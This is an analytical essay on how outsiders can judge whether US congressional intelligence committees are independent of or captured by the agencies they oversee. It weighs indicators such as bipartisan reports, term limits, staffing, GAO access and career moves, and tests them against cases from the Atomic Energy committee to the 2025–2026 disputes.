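The CIA sent the Senate committee a formal response to the detention study in 2013. The agency admitted serious mistakes in running the program but rejected the conclusion that it had systematically misled Congress and the public. It also maintained that interrogations of detainees had produced valuable intelligence. A dispute this specific helps outsiders because they can compare the two accounts claim by claim once both are public.

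A finding may be disputed because it is wrong. Church suggested early in his inquiry that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant", outside anyone's control. A critical review in The Washington Times (2018) objects that testimony showed presidents had ordered many of the misdeeds, and that Church had to retreat from the charge. Gary Hart, a committee member, recalled in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2021), that he and several colleagues sensed that presidents had ordered actions beyond the agency's charter. Church's retreat counts in the inquiry's favor, because adversarial overseers are supposed to test claims independently, including their own.

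Disputes over declassification are easier to observe than most disagreements between a committee and an agency. President Ford asked the Church Committee not to publish its report on assassination plots, and the committee published it anyway in November 1975. The joint inquiry released its report in 2003 without a 28-page section on possible foreign support for the hijackers. Graham campaigned for years for the section's release, and the government published most of it in 2016. In the detention case, the committee voted in April 2014 to seek publication of a summary, then argued with the administration for months over how much to black out. The summary ran to about 500 pages, while the full study of more than 6,700 pages remained secret.

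A captured committee could easily have avoided each of these conflicts by accepting the president's objection or filing the study away, and few voters would have known there was anything to publish. However, publication does not always indicate conflict, because officials may be glad to release a critical report. In July 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified a House staff report that attacked an intelligence assessment from the Obama administration, and its publication suited the president she served.

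### Votes, dissents and party advantage

A harsh report is less likely to be simply an attack on a president when both parties support it. The inquiries differ widely in how much bipartisan support they had.

| Report | Support | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Church Committee, final report, 1976 | Most members of both parties signed | Two Republicans, John Tower and Barry Goldwater, did not sign |
| Joint inquiry into September 11, 2002 | Both parties | Several members added their own views |
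| Senate detention study, 2012 | Approved 9 to 6, with one Republican in favor | Republicans wrote minority views defending much of the CIA's account |
| House Russia report, 2018 | Republicans only | Democrats wrote minority views |
| Senate Russia report, final volume, 2020 | Approved 14 to 1 | Groups from each party added separate conclusions |
| House review of September 11 reforms, 2026 | Leaders of both parties put their names to it | – |

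The two Russia reports are worth comparing because the committees examined some of the same evidence. In January 2017 the intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in the 2016 election and that President Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump. Republicans on the House committee agreed that Russia had interfered but faulted the agencies' analysis of Putin's aims. The Senate committee, which also had a Republican chairman, reviewed the same assessment and found it sound.

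Counting only disagreement with the agencies would make the House report look more independent than the Senate's. Yet the House report's criticism helped its writers' own party and president, and no Democrat endorsed it. The Senate committee, which interviewed more than 200 witnesses, supported an agency judgment that the president disliked. In the same investigation, it criticized the FBI's handling of a dossier of unverified allegations about Trump. An independent reading of the evidence would be expected to produce this mix of support and criticism.

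The House Republicans would probably have criticized the analysis of Putin's aims whether or not it was sound, so their criticism is weak evidence of their independence from the agencies, though they may still have been right. A finding is better evidence of independence when it hurts the side that produced it. The detention study only partly meets this test. Most of its supporters were Democrats examining a Republican administration's program, but by 2014 they were pressing the CIA under a Democratic president to let them publish it.

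Personal ambition raises a similar problem. The Church Committee held televised hearings, and photographers took a picture of Church holding up a CIA poison dart gun. The Cipher Brief's *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA* calls the picture iconic. Church ran for president the following year. The hearing was partly theater, but the gun was real, and the committee's written reports contained evidence that others could check. Staging is therefore a better reason to discount what members say on camera than to dismiss the documents they publish.

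### Whether recommendations led to change

The Church Committee's final report contained dozens of recommendations, and scholars still disagree about what they achieved. Johnson (2000), in *Bombs, Bugs, Drugs, and Thugs*, reviews the historian Kathryn Olmsted's argument that the 1975 inquiries brought little reform because Congress remained unwilling to oversee the agencies. Richard Helms, a former CIA director whom the investigators had treated harshly, made the same point with less regret. He asked, "Where is the legislation, the great piece of legislation," that was supposed to follow?

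Part of the record supports the inquiry's critics. Reformers drafted a 276-page charter for the intelligence agencies, but Congress passed a three-page law instead. Johnson replies that counting laws misses the most important result, daily monitoring by two permanent committees and their staff. He also points to a 1978 law that requires a special court to review requests for national security wiretaps. Johnson was partly assessing his own work, but the court and the committees did not exist before the inquiry.

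Even when a recommendation is adopted, it may not have been a defeat for the agency. The Cipher Brief's article argues that the CIA itself helped create the Senate committee. An agency facing hostile investigators may well prefer a permanent committee it can get to know.

It is also hard to say which report caused a reform. The joint inquiry recommended a new director of national intelligence, but Congress created the post in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission had made the same recommendation with much more publicity. In 2015 Congress limited government interrogators to methods in the Army's field manual. The detention study had built support for this limit, although President Obama had already imposed a similar one by executive order in 2009.

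The August 2026 review by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence is mainly this kind of follow-up. The committee examined those of the 9/11 Commission's 41 recommendations that concerned the intelligence agencies, asking whether Congress had adopted, modified or declined each one and how well the reforms had worked. For example, Congress established the National Counterterrorism Center that the Commission proposed, but the committee notes that the center never took on the full operational role the Commission had intended. Such systematic checking is valuable because a list of laws passed would show that recommendation as carried out.

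The review is much weaker evidence of adversarial oversight than the detention study. The committee was judging decisions made up to 22 years earlier, and most of the people who made them have left government. The committee wrote the review as an unclassified document, which left little to dispute, and in the opening letter the members reaffirm their commitment to supporting the people who work in intelligence. Some of the criticism is of Congress rather than the agencies. Either an independent or a captured committee could have published a review like this, so it is clearer evidence of effort and cooperation between the parties than of independence.

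Critical reports also arrive too late to help much in judging overseers while they are in office. The FBI began its smear campaigns in 1956, and the Church Committee described them twenty years later. The CIA began its detention program in 2002, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published its summary in 2014. By then the committee had new leaders and many new members. A report can show that its authors were willing to challenge an agency and also raise the question of what their predecessors knew and why they published nothing.

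## Who serves on the committees, and for how long

Even a committee that works in secret has a public membership list, so outsiders can see who has served, for how long and what they did next. Congress once treated length of service as a safeguard against capture, and when it created the intelligence committees, it limited how long members could stay. Snider, in *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), explains that Congress mainly wanted to stop the agencies from co-opting their overseers. It also wanted more of its members to learn about intelligence. (Britt Snider had been the Senate committee's general counsel and then the CIA's inspector general, and the CIA published his history.)

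### Term limits and turnover

Zegart worked out what share of members served on a committee for at least ten years between 1975 and 2008.

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

Much of this gap comes from term limits. For most of the period, the Senate committee limited members to eight years, and the House committee limited them to six at first and eight later. A member could reach ten years only through an exception or by leaving and coming back. The limits don't explain why most House committee members stayed four years or less. In the 1993–94 Congress, 11 of that committee's 19 members were new.

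Term limits could also remove many experienced members at once. In 1984 Barry Goldwater, then chairman of the Senate committee, warned that nine or ten members, including himself, would have to leave at the same time. He could not get the committee to agree on a change.

Zegart doubts that fear of co-optation explains the term limits. The Armed Services Committees face the same danger, yet their members may stay indefinitely, and only five of the 52 committees in Congress had term limits when she wrote. She thinks members like the limits because they can soon move to committees that do more for their voters. Congress may still have adopted the limits because it feared capture, then kept them because they suited members.

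The Senate dropped its limit on committee service after the 9/11 Commission recommended doing so in 2004. Snider reports that the House did the same, but Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2022 that House members still had to leave just as they were learning the subject.

### Knowledge or closeness

Short service is a problem because almost no member arrives knowing much about intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had worked for an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of Armed Services members have military experience. Senator Bob Graham said that learning the basics "exhausts half" of an eight-year term. Until then, members depend heavily on agency briefings. Their staff can only partly correct this. Mary Sturtevant, a Senate committee aide quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 1992 that the staff too were "especially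 reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee".

Long service can also make members more persistent. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, recalls in the committee's *HPSCI Members Talk Recent Oversight Efforts on the Republican Study Committee Podcast* (2025) that Representative Brad Wenstrup asked every year for the FBI's file on a 2017 shooting at a congressional baseball practice. The committee got the file after about seven years and published a critical report. A committee of newcomers might have let the request lapse, though Wenstrup, a Republican, had an unusually strong reason to keep asking because the gunman had attacked Republican members of Congress.

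Time on the committee does not guarantee knowledge. In December 2006 Silvestre Reyes, an experienced member who was about to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told a reporter that al-Qaeda, a Sunni group, was Shi'ite.

The case against long service is that members may grow close to the officials they see every week. They also acquire a record to defend. Unlike a newcomer, a senator who approved a secret program in her second year has a reason to defend it in her eighth, because she would be partly responsible if it failed.

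Under both arguments, a member's questions should become better informed over the years, but they should also become tougher if inexperience is the main problem and softer if closeness is. A researcher could test this by scoring members' questions each year for knowledge and toughness. The study would have to follow individuals instead of comparing veterans with newcomers, because members who admire the agencies may choose to stay longer. It would also have to allow for changes of president and for members who became chairs, since both affect how members speak. The Senate's decision to drop its term limit allows a further comparison with the House.

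Nobody appears to have run this test, and public hearings would provide very little data for it. At the rates Johnson found between 1975 and 1990, a member would have attended about five in eight years. Closed hearings would provide far more. A committee could let a historian with a security clearance score old transcripts and publish only the averages by length of service.

### Members removed by their leaders

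Some turnover reflects party discipline. Brookings' *The cautionary tale of the House Intelligence Committee's recent failures* points out that party leaders alone choose the House committee's members, while the chair and the senior minority member choose its staff. In the Senate, individual members choose some of the staff.

House leaders have used this power openly in recent years. In January 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican, refused to seat two Democrats, Eric Swalwell and Adam Schiff. Schiff was a former chairman of the committee and had led the impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Two years later Speaker Mike Johnson replaced the Republican chairman, Mike Turner, with Crawford. Political Wire's *House Intelligence Gets a MAGA Makeover* (2025) quotes a *Politico* report that some Republicans on the committee saw the shake-up as a warning that the House might be unwilling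 to stay independent of Trump.

These removals are good evidence that House members depend on their party leaders, which is different from being captured by an agency. Turner had promised a less partisan committee. He had also fought opposition in his own party to renew surveillance powers that the agencies wanted, so they lost an ally when he was removed. A removal would be clearer evidence of capture if the member had just clashed with an agency and the leader had no party reason to act. Distinguishing party dependence from agency capture is less useful when the president's loyalists run the agencies, because a speaker who removes members to please the president may also be silencing the agencies' critics.

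A raw turnover rate combines removals with election defeats, retirements, expired terms and moves to better committees, so researchers who use turnover as an indicator should record why each member left.

### Prestige and staff

Zegart also measured how many committee members were what she calls "movers and shakers". These are party leaders, the chairs and senior minority members of standing committees, and everyone on Appropriations. For the House, she included the members of two other powerful committees, Rules and Ways and Means.

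| Year | Senate Intelligence | House Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 (House: 1978) | 35% | 46% |
| 1987 | 73% | 47% |
| 1997 | 47% | 44% |
| 2007 | 33% | 25% |

She concludes that powerful members increasingly avoid the committees. The House figures support this, although most of the drop came after 1997. The Senate figure for 2007 is close to the one for 1977, and the unusual year is 1987, when Congress met just weeks after newspapers exposed the Iran-contra affair. The Senate figure also can't fall far, because the committee's founding resolution reserves two seats for members of Appropriations, who automatically count as powerful. They would have been two of the five powerful members in 2007.

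A fall in prestige suggests that a committee is getting weaker, but it is weak evidence of whether the committee has been captured. A senator who also sits on Appropriations can threaten an agency's funding, which makes her objections harder to ignore, but she has less time to read classified documents.

The number of staff is a better guide to what a committee can check. The Senate Intelligence Committee's full-time staff fell 15 percent, from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007. Over the same period, the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 percent and the Senate Banking Committee's stayed about the same. The House Intelligence Committee's staff grew but remained smaller than those of the House Armed Services and Banking Committees, even though the intelligence budget had doubled in about ten years.

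### Access for outside auditors

A committee with too few staff could ask GAO, Congress's auditor, for help. When Zegart wrote, about a thousand GAO employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 had the further clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence. In 2001 a GAO official, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, told Congress that GAO had stopped actively auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency gave it too little access.

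The intelligence committees have sometimes helped keep the auditors out. Senator Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chairman, tried to get GAO audits of the CIA restarted in 1977 and 1978. But Snider reports that by 1984 both committees saw GAO as a competitor. When GAO asked the CIA for three intelligence estimates that year, they supported the agency's position that GAO had to go through the committees. GAO would later audit intelligence only if one of the two committees sponsored the work, according to *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006). The committees could therefore keep auditors away by not asking for them.

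The rules have changed since then, but less than their wording suggests. The 2011 directive that exempts core intelligence work from GAO audits also instructs agencies to cooperate with the auditors "to the fullest extent possible" (Aftergood, 2011). McClanahan (2023) notes in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* that the exempt subjects include the collection and analysis of intelligence, counterintelligence, and funding. A CIA regulation applies these limits even when an intelligence committee has requested GAO's work. The CIA then sends the restricted information straight to the committee, which must interpret it without the auditors' help.

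McClanahan, an advocate for stronger GAO powers, exaggerates in saying that this leaves the auditors with "basically nothing". GAO (2025) counted 122 recommendations it had made to the director of national intelligence since July 2011. The director's office had carried out 72 of them, and 44 remained open. All of the recommendations, however, concerned management, facilities, the workforce or the vetting of personnel. Jamison (2026) reports in *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* that GAO was still pressing the office on vetting in July 2026.

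GAO has been able to examine more sensitive matters at the FBI, which does both police and intelligence work. In a restricted report from January 2026, described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026), GAO examined the FBI's power to gather information on people without legal grounds for a criminal investigation. The FBI had used this power on more than 1,000 journalists, religious organizations, politicians and others.

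An agency's refusal to cooperate with auditors is weak evidence about its overseers. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that agencies outside intelligence have also refused to give GAO records recently, sometimes because the request came from a member of the minority party. The committee's own attitude toward auditors is better evidence. A committee that asks GAO to check an agency's claims risks a finding that neither the committee nor the agency can control. A captured committee would prefer to avoid that risk, although a committee might also keep auditors out to prevent leaks or protect its jurisdiction.

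### Medals

The CIA gave Senator Pat Roberts its Agency Seal Medal in 2007, after a two-year term with no authorization act, and that timing makes the medal look like a reward for undemanding oversight. The CIA (2007) said it recognized ten years of service. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, thanked Roberts for helping to secure "steady funding" and said Roberts had occasionally taken the agency to task. Pete Hoekstra, Roberts's House counterpart in the same term, received the medal in December 2010. Bovard (2010), in *Hoekstra Receives CIA’s Bootlicking Award*, saw it as a reward for helping the CIA break the law.

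The CIA's internal memo *Approval to Prepare Agency Seal Medallions and Other Gifts* (1984) makes an innocent explanation more likely. In it, the agency's head of congressional liaison asked for medallions for five House members who were leaving the committee after six years, the longest the rules then allowed. The CIA had already approved one for the chairman, Edward Boland. Al Gore, who was leaving after four years to run for the Senate, was the only departing member who was to get no special recognition.

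Boland had sponsored the ban on CIA support for the Nicaraguan rebels, and the strictest version had become law that same month. Romano Mazzoli, also on the list, was one of the two junior members who had pressed Boland to monitor the agencies more closely. The agency honored both men anyway, so it was evidently rewarding length of service or just being polite. If nearly everyone who serves a full term gets a medal, receiving one is almost no evidence of capture.

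The CIA's practice may have changed by 2007, and a list of long-serving members who left without a medal would help settle that. If most of them were critics, the medal would be meaningful evidence after all. Roberts's record is mixed. In a 2006 press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House*, he took credit for getting the whole committee briefed on a secret surveillance program. But newspapers had exposed the program months earlier, and the committee was about to question Hayden, who had run it, at his confirmation hearing.

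### Careers

Porter Goss, the former CIA officer who chaired the House committee from 1997 to 2004, later became director of the CIA. A member who hopes to run an agency might avoid offending it, but has more reason to please the White House, because the president chooses the director. Goss was also an obvious candidate, since few members of Congress knew the agency as well as he did.

His record does not fit capture well. In 2004, the year of his nomination, his committee criticized the CIA's clandestine service. When he took over the agency, several of the service's senior officers resigned after clashing with his team. Three other committee members have since moved to the top intelligence posts: Mike Pompeo and Dan Coats in 2017, and John Ratcliffe in 2020. A president of their own party nominated each of them. Researchers could check whether members' questions became gentler once they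 were in the running for such a job.

Staff also move between the committees and the intelligence agencies. Snider reports that both committees hired people with intelligence backgrounds from the start, partly to show that they intended to cooperate. Daniel Childs, the Senate committee's first budget director, had managed budgets for the intelligence community, and in 1982 he returned to the CIA as its comptroller. Someone who hopes to go back may be reluctant to recommend painful cuts. The Federation of American Scientists says it is hard to think of a staff member who came from a career in civil liberties or government accountability.

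Committees may hire from the agencies because few other people can read an intelligence budget or already hold the right clearance. Former agency employees can also be tough investigators. Daniel Jones, who led the staff work on the Senate committee's detention study, had been an FBI analyst, and his colleague Alissa Starzak had been a CIA lawyer. A staff member's previous employer is therefore weak evidence of capture. It would be more worrying if nearly all the staff came from the agencies and many returned to them.

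Jobs with contractors are harder to trace because they often attract no public notice. The intelligence community's inspector general spent years investigating a former senior official who had joined a large contractor and contacted former colleagues to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. That case involved an agency official, but a committee's budget staff also make recommendations about programs that contractors build. A specialist may take such a job simply because there are few other employers to choose from. The move looks worse if the staff member had favorably reviewed the company's program shortly before leaving.

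### A former counsel's interview

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the Senate Intelligence Committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from speaking on the record about how it worked. According to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Committee Blocks Former Staffer From Talking To Press*, Divoll had described in general terms how the committee worked and what role its staff should play, without revealing secret intelligence methods. She submitted the interview for review, expecting small changes at most. The committee, with support from both parties, objected to all of it, calling the information "out of date" and "committee sensitive". It had never blocked her public comments in the ten years since she left.

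A committee can have more ordinary reasons than capture for silencing a former employee, though a captured committee might do so to hide how little it does. Divoll had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the committee's rules let its leaders decide what counts as sensitive. Members and staff may also speak more freely in closed sessions if they know colleagues won't describe the sessions later. Point of Order's *The Senate’s Legal Basis for Muzzling Former Staffers* (2013) still found the decision "somewhat curious", given how often Divoll had discussed the committee without objection.

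The timing of the decision also counts against capture. Six months earlier, the committee had approved its detention study, and its chair, Dianne Feinstein, would soon fight the CIA over the study's release. The decision still deprived the public of useful evidence. Former staff could say, without revealing any agency's secrets, how many hours they spent preparing for a typical closed hearing or how many members read the documents beforehand.

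## How the indicators perform on past cases

A useful indicator would have warned outsiders in cases where oversight later turned out to have failed. In four of the five cases below, archives or investigations have since revealed much of what outsiders could not see at the time, while the fifth is still unfolding. Critics regard all five as failures, so the cases can show which indicators miss problems, but not how often an indicator would wrongly flag a good committee.

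### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the hardest case because it would have scored well on nearly every indicator. From 1946 to 1977 it oversaw the nuclear program, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran for most of that time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, Congress sent the committee every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy, civilian or military. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation.

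The law also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and a 1954 amendment extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The committee had about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Members could serve indefinitely while keeping their other assignments, and few left. Zegart's complaints that the intelligence committees lack expertise, long-serving members and staff would not have applied to this committee.

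The joint committee also had more power over its agency than the intelligence committees have had over theirs. From 1951 the AEC had to put certain decisions before the committee and wait before acting on them. The first such rule imposed a thirty-day wait before the AEC could share restricted data with another country, and later ones covered some electricity contracts and decisions about what to classify. The committee often got its way without blocking anything, because the AEC knew that it could. (In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional.)

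The committee also fought with Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953 and withheld information that he considered part of his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee's opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured it that he shared its view of how to run the AEC. An outsider who saw these events would probably have called the committee adversarial.

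But the committee usually shared the AEC's goals. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal wrote that the committee's essence was "its positive sense of mission", meaning its dedication to developing nuclear power. From late 1949 it urged a "willing but cautious AEC" to expand its programs, and in 1955 it tried to speed up the building of civilian reactors. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In its early years it also defended the AEC against the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a budget compromise that the agency could accept.

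The committee dominated the agency more than the reverse, so this was not capture in the usual sense. McCone opposed the president's budget policies to support the committee's plans. But the committee lacked independence from the program. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Members who help make a decision are badly placed to judge it later. Senator Stuart Symington, who joined in 1971, was disturbed by the "most unbelievable influence" that Admiral Hyman Rickover, the Navy's leading advocate of nuclear submarines, had over the committee.

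An outsider could have found the problem by sorting the committee's disagreements with the AEC by what the committee wanted. The clashes that the Congressional Research Service describes were about expanding the program or about the committee's own share of power, and none was about slowing down for safety. The lack of dissent was another sign. Hosmer said that members made every effort to write reports they could all accept, and from 1958 to 1977 only four of the annual AEC bills needed a conference to settle differences between the House and Senate.

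Nobody else in Congress could correct the committee, because it guarded restricted data closely and could classify information itself. Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had.

A count of hearings by subject would have helped less, because the committee did discuss the program's dangers. Its published hearings and reports cover health effects and nuclear waste, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The committee's enthusiasm for the program doesn't prove bad judgment, since many people outside the committee shared it early in the Cold War. By the 1970s fewer did, and some members had begun to worry about safety themselves. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the following year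 and reassigned its functions (U.S. Congress, 1977).

### The CIA's overseers before 1975

The political scientist Harry Howe Ransom judged that Congress's attention to intelligence from 1947 to 1970 was "sporadic, spotty, and essentially uncritical". That was the standard view until David Barrett, also a political scientist, spent ten years searching archives, including the papers of the legislators involved and the work diaries of the CIA's legislative counsel. Snider (2006), reviewing Barrett's book in *The CIA and Congress*, writes that the relationship was livelier than anyone had thought. In 1958 alone, CIA director Allen Dulles appeared 27 times before 16 committees.

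*Legislative Oversight of Intelligence*, a short official history, describes formal hearings in this period as rare, which seems to conflict with that figure. Both can be right, because only four committees had formal charge of the CIA, so most of the sixteen did not oversee it. Many members wanted to know why the agency had failed to predict events such as the Soviet atomic test of 1949 or the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Those complaints were about the quality of the agency's intelligence, not whether its operations were legal or wise.

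The agency's own overseers were much gentler. The CIA's budget rose from $50 million in its second year to $587 million by 1953. The subcommittees supported this growth and knew that almost two-thirds of the agency's resources went to covert action. But Barrett found no record that the CIA had briefed Congress in advance on any specific covert action before the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. According to a CIA account, directors told senior members about large operations around the time they began, as a courtesy and not for approval.

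Senator Leverett Saltonstall learned about the U-2 spy plane in December 1955, a year after the program began, when CIA Director Allen Dulles stopped by his house for cocktails. Dulles then briefed the leaders of the CIA subcommittees and left it to them to tell others. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, still didn't know about the U-2 when the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960.

Barrett's findings should raise an outsider's estimate of Congress's effort, but they do little to weaken Ransom's other charge, that the overseers were uncritical. Snider asks why the Eisenhower administration took such pains to avoid congressional oversight if it was so weak. Most likely, the administration feared what might replace the existing arrangement. In 1956, when a Senate committee approved Mike Mansfield's proposal for a joint intelligence committee, Eisenhower set up a board to review the agencies,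 hoping to stop the proposal. Dulles meanwhile encouraged Senator Richard Russell to hold another meeting of his CIA subcommittee, which would help show that no new committee was necessary.

If an agency requests a meeting to improve its overseers' image, that meeting should count against the overseers' independence, but a tally of hearings would count it as effort. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 to 27. According to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*, about four hundred bills to improve intelligence oversight failed between 1947 and 1974.

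Outsiders had little to count in these years. Russell did not publicly reveal who sat on his subcommittee until 1955. But in a 1956 Senate debate, Saltonstall admitted that he would rather not know some secrets, and said that one CIA subcommittee met with the agency at least twice a year and another once a year. Those remarks gave outsiders good reason to expect abuses long before the Church Committee found them.

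### Iran-contra

In early 1986 the intelligence committees would have looked strong on most indicators. Congress had banned CIA support for the Nicaraguan rebels over the objections of a popular president, and Lee Hamilton, Johnson's model of a guardian, chaired the House committee. Yet both committees believed the White House staff who denied evading the ban.

Johnson finds it sobering that this could happen under two dedicated overseers, whom he names as Hamilton and David Boren. But Boren took over the Senate committee only in January 1987, after newspapers had exposed the affair. David Durenberger chaired it while the operation ran. Johnson also counts Durenberger among the committee's strong leaders, so his point still holds.

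The Iran-Contra affair shows that overseers can be independent and still be wrong about what is happening. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, ran the operation with money from private donors and arms sales. The congressional intelligence committees could see little of it through their budget powers and routine contacts with the CIA. None of the usual indicators would have warned an outsider, and the strict law would have been falsely reassuring.

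The one useful question would have been how the committees had checked the rumors, since they had done so by asking the people accused. Johnson's advice to put such people under oath is sensible but not enough, because he also reports that some CIA witnesses lied under oath during the Iran-contra investigation. A senior staff member told him that CIA officers "flat lied" to the Senate committee again in 1995 and 1996, about the agency's ties to a Guatemalan military officer. Records that officials wrote before anyone asked questions are harder to falsify, but the committees need to know which ones to request.

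### Interrogation and surveillance, 2001 to 2006

After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began two secret programs that later caused major disputes. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected some Americans' international calls and e-mails without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and interrogated some of them brutally. The *New York Times* exposed the surveillance in December 2005, and President Bush acknowledged the prisons in September 2006.

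Johnson's 2003 paper is an unusually good test of what an outsider could see, because he presented it in May of that year, while both programs were running and secret. He had already named the period an "Era of Congressional Acquiescence". His evidence included several things that anyone could have observed:

- Open hearings on intelligence had become less frequent.
- The executive branch had made 44 percent more decisions to classify information in 2001 than in the year before.
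- The agencies owed the House committee 87 reports on May 1, 2002, and were late with 92 percent of them.

The late reports are the strongest evidence, because the committee had asked for the information and could have punished the agencies for withholding it. Later evidence, including the failure to pass an authorization act for 2006, supported the same conclusion. Near the end of the period, the Center for American Progress' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken* reached a similar conclusion, although the center is a liberal think tank and was criticizing a Republican-controlled Congress.

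These indicators were accurate about the overseers but could not have revealed what the agencies were doing. Johnson worried about drone strikes, detention without trial and a Pentagon data-mining project, all of which were already public. He had no way to know about the waterboarding or the warrantless surveillance.

It later became clear that most of the overseers had not known either. At first the administration told only a few congressional leaders about each program, and it did not brief the full Senate committee on the interrogations until the day Bush made the program public. Senator Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was concerned about the surveillance but could not evaluate it because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy and released it after the newspaper story, but until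 then he would have appeared to have no objection.

The CIA often gave the committees false information. Kibbe (2014), in *The Senate's torture report*, writes that the detention study is full of examples of the agency's inaccurate statements about its programs. Her article for the LSE (2014) adds that the CIA withheld more than 9,000 pages from the investigators. Even a determined committee would have struggled to judge the interrogations in 2003.

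The deception does not fully excuse the committees, because members who had learned about the programs could have demanded to share the facts with their colleagues and staff. Barrett (2014), in *The Senate's CIA torture report marks a return to democratic accountability*, argues that accountability "went astray during the Bush era" and credits Senator Feinstein's determination for the fact that the public eventually learned about the interrogations. Deference to a wartime president, made worse by poor information, best fits the whole record. Johnson held a similar view in 2003. He thought overseers sometimes grew too friendly with the agencies, but that the bigger problem was a widespread belief, strongest among Republicans, that Congress should defer to the executive branch on national security.

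### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The latest complaint about the committees is that they failed to protect the agencies from the president. In the first two years of President Trump's second term, the administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. At least two of them had worked on an assessment that contradicted the White House's position on Venezuela. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, cut her office's staff by about 40 percent. The Republican-run Congress gave the removals and staff cuts little scrutiny.

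Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, says there is "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write about subjects that might be controversial. He cites a legally required survey in which employees said in 2025 that they had begun to feel political pressure. Himes belongs to the opposition and the survey is not public, but he is trying to declassify other internal reports that would let people check his account.

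The Senate committee also divided by party in July 2026, when it approved Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, over Democrats' opposition (CBS News, *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition*, 2026). Such a split is weak evidence of capture, because members of the president's party usually support his nominees whatever they think of the agencies. Party divisions over nominees are not new either. In 1997 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's choice to run the CIA, withdrew after hearings that a former committee staff member called "vitriolic".

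Several routine indicators looked healthy in the same months. The Senate committee approved its annual bill by a wide margin, and the House committee published its bipartisan September 11 review. An outsider who relied on bills and reports would have missed the dispute that mattered most to agency employees.

Whether this was capture depends on whether "the agency" means its career officers or its director. Overseers who had grown too close to the career officers would have defended them when the administration started firing them. Most Republicans did not, so capture by the career workforce is a poor explanation. Their silence suited the agencies' directors, but the president had chosen those directors, and supporting them was hard to distinguish from supporting him. Deference to the president explains both the silence and the votes on nominees, and it is the better explanation until some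 evidence distinguishes it from capture by the directors.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Himes will become chairman of the House committee in January. He plans to investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts have censored themselves. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, also urges Congress to demand answers about what it calls an assault on the intelligence community.

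The investigations will probably produce more hearings, harder questions and critical reports, so most indicators will rise. This will be weak evidence of independence, because even a partisan committee would investigate a president from the other party. The committee would also be defending career officers, and after two years of that it could become closer to them than its predecessor was. It would be more informative if Republican members supported some of the findings, or if Democrats also pursued faults unrelated to Trump. The clearest test would come if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and the same members had to decide whether to keep asking hard questions.

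### Shocks and routine

Johnson argues that oversight rises and falls because shocks produce it more reliably than routine does. In later work he called this a shock theory. A newspaper story or disaster embarrasses the agencies, and the coverage forces members to investigate. Reforms usually follow. Then attention fades, and oversight again depends on whether a few members care about it.

The routine periods are so uneven because oversight then depends on individuals. Johnson credits five of the nine chairmen of the Senate committee up to 2003, and four of the eight in the House, with strong leadership, and he includes advocates of the agencies as well as critics. When a chairman is content just to support the agencies, he writes, the rest of the committee usually is too. E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars, describes the same pattern of oversight starting in a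 crisis and stopping once the crisis is resolved in the response to Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance.

Barrett's archival research suggests that the pattern predates the intelligence committees, since Congress was already summoning CIA directors after surprises in the 1940s and 1950s. But it also shows that a shock alone is not enough to change oversight. The loss of the U-2 in 1960 brought Dulles before several committees, and the Bay of Pigs was a far worse embarrassment, yet Congress kept the same oversight arrangements until the 1970s, by which time Vietnam and Watergate had made members less willing to trust the executive branch. A theory that counts only the shocks that led to investigations will look more accurate than it is.

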